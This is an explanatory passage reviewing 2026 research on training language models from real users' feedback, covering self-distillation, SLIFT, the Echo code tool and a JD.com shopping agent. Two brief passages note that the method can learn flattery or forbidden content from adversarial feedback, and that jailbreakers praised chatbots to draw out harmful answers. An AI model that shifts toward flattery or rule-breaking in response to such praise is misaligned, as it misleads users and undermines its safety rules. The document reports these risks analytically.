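Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. One training run used conversations that another team had selected for signs of feedback, about 3 percent of the collection, and the other used a random sample.

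| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (math and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and most shrink or disappear with random conversations. The replies in the logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the model was learning from reactions to replies it might never have written. Copying those replies doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model only to imitate the replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas self-distillation raised it to 46.1.

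The method can also adapt a model to one person. To test this, another language model played a user who liked short, casual answers, and also judged the results. After 50 interactions, the trained model beat the original more than 85 percent of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted. Real people are unlikely to be as consistent as the simulated user.

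Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the reward the user has in mind. That would be a problem if the user wanted flattery or forbidden information, and the researchers acknowledge that the method alone can't distinguish benign from adversarial feedback.

### Deciding what a message should change

If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model should change its next answer to that user but not its default recipe for everyone else. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), gives this example. They had a language model sort real critical feedback and found that only 47.9 percent of it should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86 percent of the model's decisions in a sample.

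The problem hardly arose with one trainer and one learner, because the trainer's wishes defined the task. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with a method called SLIFT, which splits each user message into parts and sorts them into three types. A *Fix* is something every valid answer to the original request needs, such as a corrected fact. A *Spec* is an optional refinement, such as a kitchen analogy. A *Null*, such as an unrelated request for a poem, gives no reliable guidance on the original task.

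The method trains two small add-ons to the same language model. The first learns the Fixes by self-distillation, so they become part of the model's default behavior. The second learns from the Specs when to keep a finished reply to a request and when to suggest a refinement. Neither add-on learns from the Nulls. Qwen3-8B classified 19 percent of the parts of real users' feedback as Fixes, 43 percent as Specs and 38 percent as Nulls.

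With simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score on the MemoryBench test from 49.2 to 55.9. Self-distillation from whole messages reached 49.6. With a second model, Ministral3-14B, SLIFT scored 53.2, but only 51.1 when Fixes and Specs both went to the first add-on, which supports keeping them separate. Real feedback brought smaller gains, improving Ministral3-14B by about 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval and leaving its knowledge score unchanged.

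Li and colleagues think the quality of the feedback partly explains the difference. They counted the first feedback on a task as fully usable if it was relevant, specific, supported by the reply and possible to act on. The first feedback met this standard in 97.0 percent of simulated tasks but only 50.4 percent of real ones, and matching the types of task barely narrowed the gap. Simulated users can therefore make a method look better than it is, as simulated trainers did in Ho and colleagues' experiments.

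### What people keep and what they buy

Some users show what they wanted without saying it. A programmer who gets a poor suggestion from a code-completion tool can edit it or write something else, and the resulting code has to work. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained such a tool at Tencent on the final code its users left in place.

When the tool makes a suggestion, the program records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on or changes that surrounding text, the program extracts the text now between the two recorded parts. Another language model trims this to the part that would have been a useful suggestion at the time, and the tool learns to produce that part. It also learns from cases where it should have suggested nothing.

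Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. For users outside the company, it was 25.0 percent with the old model and 37.6 percent with the new one. The share of all code that came from the tool rose much less, from 35.2 to 38.3 percent inside the company. The tool may have become better at withholding unhelpful suggestions, which raises the acceptance rate without adding much code. The team also kept changing how it filtered and mixed the data, so the improvement reflects those changes as well as the training on users' reactions.

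This method is closer to DAgger than to TAMER, because users supply the right answer in situations that come up while they use the tool. It also has the weaknesses of demonstrations. A user's quick workaround counts as the right answer. Dong and colleagues also note that when a task takes days, it is hard to tell which suggestion contributed to the final code.

In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), Zhang, Mao and colleagues combine purchases with written feedback to train a shopping assistant for the retailer JD.com. The assistant first learns by reinforcement learning from sessions that ended in a purchase, receiving more reward the higher it ranks the product the customer bought. A language model then sorts customers' next messages into five types: explicit criticism, requirements the assistant could have inferred, plain rejection, comparisons between products,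 and changes of topic. It discards the changes of topic, and the assistant learns from the other four types by self-distillation.

| Training | Bought product ranked first | Customer's concern resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Messages only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then messages | 42.1% | 60.2% |
| Messages, then purchases | 42.0% | 59.2% |

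Each signal mainly improved what it directly measures. Zhang and colleagues recommend starting with purchases, but the two orders differ by only about eight of the 812 test messages. Messages stating requirements the assistant could have inferred were the most useful type, and removing them lowered the share of concerns resolved from 60.2 to 56.5 percent. A language model judged whether the new reply resolved each concern, and no customers tried the new assistant.

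When a conversation ended, there was no next message from the customer, so the program used a note about whether the customer had bought anything. In one example, leaving without buying counted as a complete rejection. That customer may well have been annoyed, but others leave because they are interrupted or were only browsing.

### How noisy are users' replies?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined 109 conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous reply, most of it negative. By contrast, people who trained agents on Tetris and mountain car gave more positive feedback than negative. A satisfied chatbot user has little reason to write again, whereas those trainers had nothing to do but watch and press keys. The balance of positive and negative feedback therefore seems to depend on how people can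 respond, since a heart button, for example, records only approval.

Praise was also an unreliable guide. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than others. In data from a site where people test chatbots, many of these requests came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage harmful answers. A public chatbot will always have some users with a reason to mislead it, whereas nobody teaching a program to play Tetris had one.

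Finding the feedback is also difficult. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find it in full conversations, the model found only 36 percent of the feedback messages, and 61 percent of the messages it flagged were feedback. They then had a stronger model rewrite poor replies based on the users' complaints and trained on the rewrites. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

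Part of the noise may come from how researchers measure success, because a reply can satisfy the person who complained and still look worse to someone who knows only the original question. Liu and colleagues also had an automatic judge compare two sets of replies from the same stronger model, one written using the complaint and the other from scratch. The judge picked the replies that used the complaint 19 percent of the time without access to the complaint and 48 percent of the time with it.

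Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this possibility with 500 good answers. They made four flawed versions of each answer, using a different kind of error for each version, such as swapping cause and effect. A large and a small language model then tried to improve these 2,000 flawed answers, with or without a simulated user's comment on the error. The researchers did the same with 1,000 replies from real conversations.

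| Data and model | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

They then took the cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a strong language model which version was better. On the real conversations, it chose the corrected reply 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one. A company that relied on such a judge could conclude that feedback is useless even when it is helping.

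The results with inserted errors are more reliable because the researchers knew what was wrong, and people largely agreed with the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed it (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On the real conversations, the kappa was only 0.24, so both the gains and the judge's apparent mistakes are much less certain. The models also revised the same reply the user had complained about. This shows that the complaint contains useful information, but a company training on it also needs the model to answer other people's questions better.
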